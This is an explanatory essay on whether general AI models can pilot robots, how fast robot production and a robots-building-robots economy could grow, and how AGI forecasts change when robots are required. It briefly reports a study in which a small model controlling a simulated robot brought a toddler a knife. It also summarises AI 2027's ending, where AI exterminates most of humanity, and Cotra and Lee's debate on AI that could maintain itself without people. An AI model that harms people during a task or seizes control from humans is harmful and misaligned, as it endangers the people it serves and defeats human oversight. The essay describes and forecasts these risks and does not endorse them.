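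The company XDOF has tested Astra on 16 tasks using a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each task. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well models could learn to control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, much as a new teleoperator would. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, then tried the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But the models as a group got only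 five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Specialised robot models are still better than general models at some movements. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which four leading general models all did worse than a specialised one at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One general model recognised a pot but held it awkwardly until researchers told it to grip the handles.

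General models can also misunderstand their surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) found that Claude models almost always behaved well in written scenarios but often misread their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use, but a human teleoperator would hardly ever make that mistake.

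Speed and cost are further problems. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry's reaction to Astra, puts a single decision at 18.56 seconds. One BMW production line allows a robot 37 seconds to load a part, slightly too short for two such decisions. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, most of it spent on failed attempts. A single attempt took about three minutes and cost about $12, so a more reliable model would be much cheaper per completed task even if each attempt were no faster.

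But an AI pilot may not have to make every movement. In another experiment that 数智前线 describes, a robot model proposed movements and Astra only chose among them, which raised the success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% without any new training data. O'Shei (2026) objects in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that a model in a distant data centre responds too slowly for industrial work and stops working when the connection fails. A similar division of labour would partly answer this objection, because a small model on the robot could handle balance and grip while the large one decided what to do next.

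Today's AI therefore controls robots less well than a skilled person does for most delicate work, but it is improving quickly. Playground compares robot models by how often one outscores another on the same benchmark. The best model's odds of outscoring π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence, doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. If the faster pace lasted another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, compared with about a quarter at the slower pace. The faster pace is based on only three months of data, so the range is more informative than either figure.

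Skill with robots may not come with other kinds of intelligence. Playground found that models better at coding are usually better at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 control robots much better than their coding scores predict. Playground believes their developers trained them specifically for robots. If so, an AI could be superhuman at mathematics and still be bad at controlling robots, but its developers could probably correct this within months.

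### Why do so few people pilot robots for a living?

If existing robot bodies were good enough for most manual jobs, employers could already hire people to operate them remotely. Many people in poorer countries would operate a robot in America for a few dollars an hour, yet hardly anyone does. Sceptics conclude that the bodies are inadequate, in which case controlling them with smarter AI would make little difference.

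But a robot that can do a job may still be too expensive to use. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and works 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for three years. Its body then costs about $5.60 an hour. If the operator earns $2 an hour and the robot works a third as fast as a person on site, using it to do an hour of human work costs about $23. An American labourer earns $13 to $26 an hour, so most employers would save little or nothing.

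Better control could make the same robot worth using. If an AI doubled the robot's speed and cost $1 an hour, an hour's worth of human work would cost about $10. Such a speedup is plausible because the robot's strength and dexterity are only part of the reason human operators are slow. Operators usually can't feel what the robot touches, their controls don't match its joints, and signals take time to cross an ocean. An AI could read the joint sensors directly and run on computers nearby. At present, though, half an hour of robot time costs $115, or $230 an hour, which is over 100 times the hourly cost of a human operator in this example.

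There have also been few suitable robots to pilot. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and many owners use teleoperation to record training data rather than to do work. Some customers would object to a stranger looking around their home or factory through a robot's cameras.

Robots can do a lot when people pilot them. Students built a wheeled two-armed robot from about $30,000 of parts and used it to cook a meal, make a bed and empty a dishwasher. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* lists a wheeled robot from the Swiss company Embodied AI that people have teleoperated from the start and that has passed 98% reliability benchmarks in factories.

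The rarity of teleoperators is therefore good evidence that robots seldom pay for themselves when a person controls them, but weaker evidence that they couldn't do the work with a better operator. Such an operator could work around many of the hardware's smaller limitations, though not a hand that is too weak for its load.

### Can AI design better bodies without building them?

Inference Magazine argues that superhuman AI couldn't overcome the limits of current hardware by thinking alone. Engineers develop a robot hand by choosing a design, building a prototype, testing it and using the results to choose the next design. AI could make these choices almost instantly, but somebody would still have to build and test the prototypes.

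For example, the research agency ARIA is also funding a robot skin that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it. An AI model could suggest promising new materials for the skin, but it would have to learn from laboratory measurements, and researchers would need more measurements to check its suggestions. AI could also work out where to put the sensors so that the wiring fits and the skin still bends. However, simulation would be an imperfect substitute for testing the skin's durability over a month of heavy use.

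Wear is hard to simulate because parts can fail in ways nobody has thought to include. For example, a simulator that treated circuit boards as rigid would have missed the bent board that made Agility's humanoids fall over.

Better simulation could still save more time than faster thinking. Suppose a new robot hand takes 12 rounds of development, each with one week of design, three weeks of building and four weeks of testing, for a total of 96 weeks. If AI cuts the design work in each round to an hour, the project still takes about 84 weeks. If simulation also rules out most of the bad designs before they are built, so that only three rounds are needed, the project takes about 21 weeks.

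A company with enough money could also build 20 prototypes and wear them out at the same time. Each round of testing would take just as long, but the engineers would learn more from it. They could shorten some tests by running parts under heavier loads, although they would need to check that the parts fail in the same way under normal loads.

According to Inference Magazine, the answer depends mainly on how good physics simulations are. If a computer could predict how strong, heavy, durable and easy to manufacture a new robotic shoulder would be, most hardware research could be done on computers. Otherwise, the supply of prototypes will limit progress. The same is true of new ways to train robots, since researchers usually have to test them on real machines.

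But manufacturers could expand production before robot hands were perfect, while researchers worked on the more difficult tasks. Denain and Rivière point out that the jobs most likely to create demand soon, such as warehouse work and light manufacturing, don't require full human dexterity.

### How fast can people build robots?

In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks. Their figures for 2025 show how much the starting points differ.

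| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If the trend in humanoid production continued, manufacturers would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't rely on this trend because it starts from a small number and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

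So far, production has almost kept up with a six-month doubling time, which means four times as many robots each year, or about 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. By the end of September, the total had passed 38,000, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). To reach 64,000, manufacturers would have to ship about 26,000 in the last quarter, over 60% more than in the third. Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 for the year, and a total of 50,000 would mean a doubling time of about seven months.

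These counts are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two other estimates for the first half of 2026. One research firm counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance said Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000.

The growth is also weak evidence of demand for robots that do useful work. Entertainment, data collection and research accounted for over 60% of the shipments that Counterpoint counted in the first half of the year. Manufacturing accounted for 13%, and warehousing and logistics for 5%. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

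Market researchers expect slower growth after this year. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a similar forecast of 500,000. According to Fortune (2026), the research firm Omdia thinks annual shipments could pass a million by the early 2030s. These forecasts would be much too low if a robot could do most manual jobs.

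To estimate the effect of such a breakthrough, Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the surge multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. They imagined a surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027, when manufacturers might be making 200,000 humanoids a year. Growth at wartime rates would bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

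The time needed to build factories would probably keep it below that. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think that a determined company could build a robot factory in six to nine months in China, but would need two years or more in most Western countries. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford converted one in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

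The factories would also have to be very large. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could produce about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, much like a car factory. Ten million robots a year would then require

10 million / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Around 40,000 people would have to build them, and 40,000 to 120,000 would have to run them.

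### The shortage of reducers

Most humanoid components are plentiful. Manufacturers make seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The exception is precision gearboxes, called reducers. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 of them.

The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, a type that suits joints carrying heavy loads, and Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six. The most humanoids this supply could support is therefore

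3 million / 6 = 500,000 a year

Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, impose the same limit, since the world makes about 2 million a year and each robot needs four. These limits assume that humanoid makers could buy every reducer, but other industries need them too. Skilled hands would make the shortage worse, because designs like Tesla's current one, with about 50 actuators in each hand, could at least triple the number of reducers in a robot.

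This limit should rise, because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. They don't require clean rooms, and their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 without any surge in demand. If demand surges, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Their estimates for the end of 2030, after a surge that begins at the end of 2027, combine the limits on factories and reducers.

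| Humanoids made per year | How likely Denain and Rivière consider it |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer output expands aggressively and factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

These estimates assume human managers and no help from robots. A superhuman AI manager might beat these estimates by finding a design with fewer reducers, coordinating thousands of suppliers or spotting a faulty production line before it was finished. But it would still have to wait for the first new factories to be built. If robots don't become useful enough to start the surge until 2030, the same growth would reach these numbers in about 2033.

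### How much work could ten million robots do?

If people work eight hours a day, the number of workers that a fleet of robots could match is

robots × (hours a day / 8) × speed relative to a person

For ten million robots, the result varies widely.

| Speed relative to a person | Hours a day | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 20 | 2.5 million |
| 40% | 20 | 10 million |
| Equal | 20 | 25 million |
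| Double | 24 | 60 million |

Ten million robots would be a huge success for the robotics industry but would change the world economy only slightly. Denain and Rivière say that billions of people do physical work. If the number is 2 billion, ten million robots would add between about 0.1% and 3% to the world's manual labour. At human speed they would add 1.25%, which is less than many countries' workforces grow in a year.

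Matching all 2 billion workers at human speed would take 800 million robots. At a constant 10 million a year, factories would need 80 years to make them, and the first ones would wear out long before the last were built. If output started at 10 million and doubled every year, total production would pass 800 million in the seventh year. Whether robots become numerous within a decade therefore depends much more on how fast production grows than on how many robots the first factories make.

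Robots could speed up that growth by working in the factories that make them. Denain and Rivière estimate that plants making ten million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 staff. About 48,000 robots could replace them if they worked at human speed for 20 hours a day, and the plants would produce that many in less than two days. The mines, power stations and component suppliers would need many more workers, but robots could take over those jobs as well.

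### What happens when robots build robots?

This feedback loop is the industrial explosion. In Forethought's account, AI first directs human workers, and autonomous factories take over as robots become better than people at one task after another. Some machines make parts and others make the machines that make the parts, so the system as a whole can reproduce even if no single robot can copy itself. At first, robots might mostly make more robots, because that would be so valuable. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things, because smaller objects are faster to make.

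The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long the first doubling would take if robots directed by unlimited AI made all the new robots with today's physical technology.

The first method compares the value of a factory with the value of what it makes:

doubling time = value of the physical capital / value it adds in a year

A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value each year could in principle pay for a copy of itself in a year. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of about two years. Forethought prints these amounts in billions, but they should be trillions, since manufacturing was roughly a tenth of the $26 trillion US economy that year. This mistake doesn't affect the doubling time. Forethought's summary table also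 prints both of its formulas upside down, but its examples use them correctly.

Forethought then makes several corrections. Complex factories often take more than a year to build. Human workers also account for about half the cost of making physical capital, so robots would have to replace their labour. But automated factories can run day and night, and superhuman management might make them two to four times as productive. Forethought concludes that the doubling time would be roughly a year or less.

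The calculation leaves out two other effects. New factories can help to build the next ones before the total has doubled, which shortens the doubling time, but machines also wear out, which lengthens it. If a fraction d of the capital needs replacing each year, then

doubling time = 0.69 / (value added per dollar of capital − d)

The US figures give 1.4 years without wear, or 1.8 years if a tenth of the capital wears out each year. The figures cover only manufacturing, which is a bigger problem than wear. A self-reproducing industry would also need power stations and mines, which generally need more capital for each dollar of value they add. Including them would lengthen the estimate, perhaps enough to cancel much of the gain from better management.

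### How long would a robot take to pay for itself?

Forethought's second method treats a robot as a worker who saves up to buy another robot. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night could do three times as much, and expert AI direction might double that again, so it would earn $240,000. If a robot costs $100,000, it pays for a new one in

100,000 / 240,000 = 0.42 years

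or about five months.

Forethought considers this too optimistic because the price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. A factory owner normally recovers the cost of buildings and machines over many years, perhaps ten. If the number of robots has to double in one year, the factories have to double as well, and each robot has to cover ten times as much of their cost. Let f be the share of a robot's present price that pays for factories, and T the doubling time in years. The robot breaks even when

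240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − f + f × 10/T)

The doubling time is 1.1 years if f is 20%, about 1.5 years if f is 50%, and only 2 years even if factories make up the whole price.

Building faster also costs more, because doubling the number of robots in five months would require builders to finish new factories in weeks. Forethought thinks these extra costs become small at a doubling time of about two years, so it raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less, because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay may account for half of a robot's cost.

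The estimate depends heavily on how productive the robots are. A robot working at human speed for 20 hours a day would generate $100,000 a year instead of $240,000. With f at 20%, the doubling time would then be 1.9 years. Wages would also fall as robots became common, so each robot would take longer to pay for itself. However much revenue robots generate, the number that can be built is also limited by the supply of parts such as reducers.

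Forethought puts less weight on this method than on the first. It also says the real process might be faster, because people would help at the start and could convert existing factories. In-demand products such as solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years. Forethought suggests a doubling time on the order of a year in its main text, but ends its appendix with "a few years". The longer figure seems safer for the first doublings, when companies would still be setting up mines, power stations and parts suppliers at close to human speed.

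### Why later doublings could be quicker

If robot technology stopped improving, the doubling time would stay the same until materials or energy ran short. But products usually get cheaper as companies make more of them. If making a robot took half as much work, robots would multiply twice as fast.

Forethought uses evidence from other industries to estimate how soon this would happen. In the table, a lower number means faster improvement.

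| Sector | Doublings of production before cost halves |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK | 1 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| The economy as a whole | 3 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |

ARK's figure would be the most relevant, but the firm doesn't publish the data behind it. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles.

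Suppose there are 10 million robots, the first doubling takes a year, and costs halve after every three doublings. The first three doublings would then take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. There would be 80 million robots after three years, 640 million after four and a half, and over 5 billion after five and a quarter. That is much faster than the ten to twenty years Lee expects between a working prototype and mass use. If the first doubling took three years instead, all these times would triple, and the total would pass 5 billion after nearly 16 years.

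Growth could easily be slower than this calculation suggests. Forethought acknowledges that one necessary kind of machine or building would hold back growth if it improved more slowly than the rest and nothing could replace it. Electricity supply is a likely candidate, since energy technologies often need many doublings before their cost halves. Factory construction is another, since a doubling time of three months would be impossible if every doubling had to wait for new factories that took six to nine months to build.

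Forethought uses biology to estimate how fast machines could ultimately multiply. Fruit flies, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks, so Forethought considers a doubling time of days or weeks a reasonable limit for machines. It also estimates that 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoids as energy-efficient as people, so in principle energy wouldn't stop growth for a long time. These animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they don't have to make steel, magnets or computer chips. Their growth therefore doesn't show that an industrial economy could grow as quickly with any technology that engineers know how to build.

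## How do forecasts change when capable robots are required?

Hardly any forecasters give separate dates for the same AI with and without capable robots. The best alternative is to compare forecasts that require different abilities, although these usually differ in other ways too.

### Two versions of AGI

The forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions from the public and combines them into a median, the date by which an event has an even chance of having happened. Two of its questions ask when AI will become general. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets the lower standard. A single system must:

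- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat with it and try to tell it from a person, at the level of the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90% on a test in which only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

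The stricter question involves a robot. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on a prediction market, lists what one system must do:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask questions meant to expose a machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people
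- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each

A copy from March 2026, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, gives the same criteria but without the 75% minimum in each subject.

The system can't be a bundle of separate programs. For example, it has to be able to identify the parts of the car as it builds it. A general model that controls a pair of arms could therefore qualify, but a specialised robot model that can't pass exams could not. The question doesn't require reliability, low cost or large numbers of robots. One demonstration is enough, so a robot that finished the car on its twentieth attempt could count even if it were useless in a factory.

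In mid to late 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was 3 September 2027 for the easier question and 8 November 2030 for the stricter one. Forecasters were very unsure about both: the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the first and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the second.

We can't attribute the 38-month gap between the medians to robots alone, because the stricter question also has a harder Turing test and adds programming and a broad exam. AI already does well at programming and exams, so those may add little to the gap, but the Turing test, a two-hour interrogation by hostile judges, could take longer to pass.

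Any extra criterion also tends to delay the date, even if it is no harder than the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will meet all the other criteria by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance that it will build the car by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

so the median for the whole list comes later than the median for either part. If the same advances in AI would achieve both, the delay is smaller.

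The easier question is also a poor measure of intelligence apart from robotics. AI that proves famous theorems won't struggle with a school mathematics exam, so the question's resolution date may depend more on when somebody trains a system on an old video game under the right conditions and arranges the Turing test. In late 2024, the easier question's median was 14 October 2026, while the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 1 January 2032. The gap has since shrunk from over five years to just over three, but almost half of that reduction came from the easier question's date moving later.

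Metaculus's forecasts aren't fully consistent with each other either. Its forecasters expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after the weaker kind of AGI. Adding that to the weaker AGI's median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for a system that can pass exams and build a model car. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and the gap could easily come from who answered each question, since only 357 people answered the one on superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the stricter AGI question.

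Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on how to score AGI forecasts, reports that the expert panel LEAP defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost. In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, the median date was 2050. LEAP's definition doesn't require robots, yet its median date is 19 years later than Metaculus's date for AI that can assemble a car. LEAP's higher standard for mental work may explain some of the difference. Its panel also includes superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had.

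The same Korean article criticises the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, for predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Without a definition, it is unclear whether the prediction requires a robot.

### What forecasters expect of robots

Metaculus also runs a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI. Exmateriae, the forecaster who announced the series, has written questions about robots in homes, factories and wars. In early December 2026, Metaculus estimated that general-purpose robots would be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032. It gave an 80% chance that, before 2031, some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing.

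The most useful comparison with the model car is the Metaculus question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. In mid-2026 its estimate was 13 August 2030, three months before the median for the stricter AGI question. Both tasks involve fitting small parts together from a known design, so the similar dates suggest that the car task may well be what makes the AGI date later. However, a robot on sale to the public is a higher standard than a single demonstration, and only 19 people had made a forecast.

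Forecasts for household robots are later for tasks where a mistake could do more harm. A late-2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) also lists a forecast of April 2032 for a reliable, general household robot, about two years after the date by which Levine sees an even chance of a robot housekeeper. The median forecast for a robot that people can buy and trust to change a baby's nappy is July 2041. Changing a nappy requires skill with soft material and a wriggling child, but safety probably accounts for much of the extra nine years, because few parents would accept an unreliable machine.

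Forecasters have become more optimistic about cheap robots. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* covers a robot that costs less than $20,000 and learns new tasks from video. The estimated chance rose from 50% in late 2025 to 74% in mid-2026. The price requirement is easier to meet than learning from video. A basic Unitree G1 already costs less than $20,000, but forecasters noted that complex tasks still required teleoperation.

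These questions have few forecasters, often 10 to 30, so one or two people can move an estimate. The estimates are more useful for ranking tasks than for predicting the year.

The median forecast on Metaculus is that the world economy will grow by 7.4% a year five years after AGI arrives, a rate that would double output in just under ten years. This is far below the 30% a year in the strictest economic definitions of transformative AI, though only 35 people had answered.

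### A 0.4% chance by 2043

The most explicit calculation that includes robots is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's contest for essays on AI. The essay uses a demanding definition, under which AI must be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and companies must already have deployed it on a large scale. The contest's judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%.

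Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, split the outcome into ten conditions. They estimated the chance of each by 2043, assuming that the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4%. The table shows what the total would become if each condition in turn were certain.

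| Condition | Their estimate | Total if this were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 0.67% |
| AI learns faster than people | 40% | 1.0% |
| AI costs less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 2.5% |
| Engineers invent cheap, good robots and make enough of them | 60% | 0.67% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 0.87% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
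| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.44% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.57% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.44% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.42% |

Without the robot condition, the forecast is still below 1%. Running costs matter much more. If the conditions on running costs, fast learning, and chips and power were all certain to be met, the forecast would be 13.6%, and removing the robot condition as well would raise it to 22.6%. The 60% probability given to the robot condition therefore lowers the forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point in the original calculation but by nine points in this one, so robots matter more to a forecaster who is confident about the other conditions.

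Without the robot condition, the forecast still includes some physical requirements. The definition covers nearly all valuable tasks, so the AI must learn manual work quickly and control machines cheaply. A forecast for mental work alone would need new estimates for several of the other conditions.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The method is fair only if the list leaves out no alternative routes and each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. They believe they met both requirements, and they did allow for AGI speeding up work on robots. But their 60% estimate for robots is hard to judge without knowing when that AGI arrives. Engineers would have one year to deploy robots widely if it arrives in 2042, but fifteen years if it arrives in 2028.

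### How the estimates have aged

Events since 2023 have weakened the most pessimistic estimate, the 16% for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate of how much computation AGI would need on the human brain, which they put at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. Hardware might become 100 times better within 15 years, which would still leave AI about 1,000 times too expensive if it needed as much computation as a brain.

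AI now does some demanding mental work for much less than that suggests. The Claude agents that studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or

18,000 / 800 = $22.50 an hour

That is just below the $25 limit, and the agents outperformed human researchers, but one well-defined project doesn't show that AI can do all mental work at this price. General models that control robots directly are far above the limit, costing about $230 an hour on Playground's hardest tasks, excluding the robot itself.

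The 40% for fast learning also looks low for short tasks. The essay argued that many human skills take years of practice, with feedback after each attempt, and that AI would need new ways to learn them faster. After pretraining, Generalist's GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot recordings per task, but nobody has shown that a robot can learn a whole trade, such as plumbing, in less time than an apprentice.

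The political conditions are harder to score because most of the period up to 2043 lies ahead. Their effect depends on how early AI arrives. A war or depression that delays AI by five years would prevent success by 2043 if AI were due in 2041, but not if it were due in 2030. Faster progress therefore raises several of the ten estimates at once.

Suppose we change algorithms to 95%, fast learning to 80%, running costs to 60%, and chips and power to 80%. Suppose we also raise the combined chance of avoiding all five derailments from 38% to 60%, because there would be more time to recover, but leave robots at 60%. The total is then

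0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.13

or 13%, and about 22% without the robot condition. These new inputs are only illustrative, but they show that the claim of less than 1% depends mostly on 2023 estimates about computation and learning. Someone could accept its view of robots completely and still reach a total more than 30 times higher.

### Forecasts that leave robots until later

The best-known short-timeline forecasts treat robots as a result of advanced AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, AI assistants have sped up its algorithmic progress by 50%. Further speedups come from better software and larger data centres, and do not require robots.

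In the scenario, robots become important in 2028, after AI has overtaken people at research. Superhuman AI designs them, governments set aside special economic zones for the new factories, and OpenBrain converts car plants. Production reaches a million machines a month by mid-2028, counting vehicles and factory equipment as well as humanoids. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, AI exterminates most of humanity in 2030, after robots have built an economy that can run without people.

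The scenario's million machines a month is 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière thought manufacturers might make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if the expansion went well under ordinary human management. The scenario's figure includes simpler machines, but the scenario still assumes that superhuman planning saves about two years of factory building. Readers can therefore accept its dates for AI research without accepting those for the robot economy.

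The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, now updates its forecasts every few months. Its three main milestones are all about mental work.

- An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
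- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last definition covers only cognitive tasks, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) specifies. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shortens it to "virtually all tasks", but also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. An AI that met the definition could plan an operation better than every surgeon, but would not have to be able to perform it.

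In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

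The main reason for this change was METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. Even with the most aggressive assumptions, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. The forecasters also extrapolated the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs, how much AI speeds up researchers, and AI's judgment about which experiments to run. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had added AI revenue and the speed of software engineers as evidence. News about robots did not cause the change, and none of these measures depends directly on progress in household robots.

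These forecasts concern an earlier milestone, so they don't show that forecasters agree robots are unimportant. A person could consistently give a 50% chance to superhuman research in 2027 and a 10% chance to a self-sufficient robot economy by 2035.

### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Cotra and Lee both forecast the milestone that requires the most physical capability, AI that could maintain and expand itself after every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and says it could well happen sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

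Lee allows 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and mass use. That accounts for all but 30 to 40 years of his median, so slow production can't be his only reason for such a long forecast. He also thinks the prototype is a long way off and that much of the remaining work will be hard to automate.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what today's humanoids lack. Cotra thinks poor software limits them more than poor bodies do, as it did with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make many existing machines useful at once. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but doubts it would have adequate bodies to control. He emphasises touch, energy use and wear. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger, while a robot may need a new motor after a week. He compares this to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but not a machine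 that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird.

Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend if robots with adequate bodies existed and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall fairly predictably as output rises, but said repairs could still make the robots uneconomical. His objection is strongest when people have to do the repairs. He acknowledged that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could cope with weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing the robots.

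Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an almost automated economy would still need. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might one day need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks this is far too few, because the remaining manual tasks are scattered across the world. He suggested tens of millions, but said the number could be in the millions or hundreds of millions.

Unwritten knowledge is another source of delay. Lee asked how long the rest of humanity would take to restart the world's chip factories if all their employees vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it might take decades, since thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings keep particular machines running. Cotra replied that companies could train AI on this work before any such disaster, because chip production is so profitable. She added that a sufficiently capable AI could read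 the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first argument is stronger for chip factories than for their many obscure suppliers, where a company would gain much less from collecting the training data.

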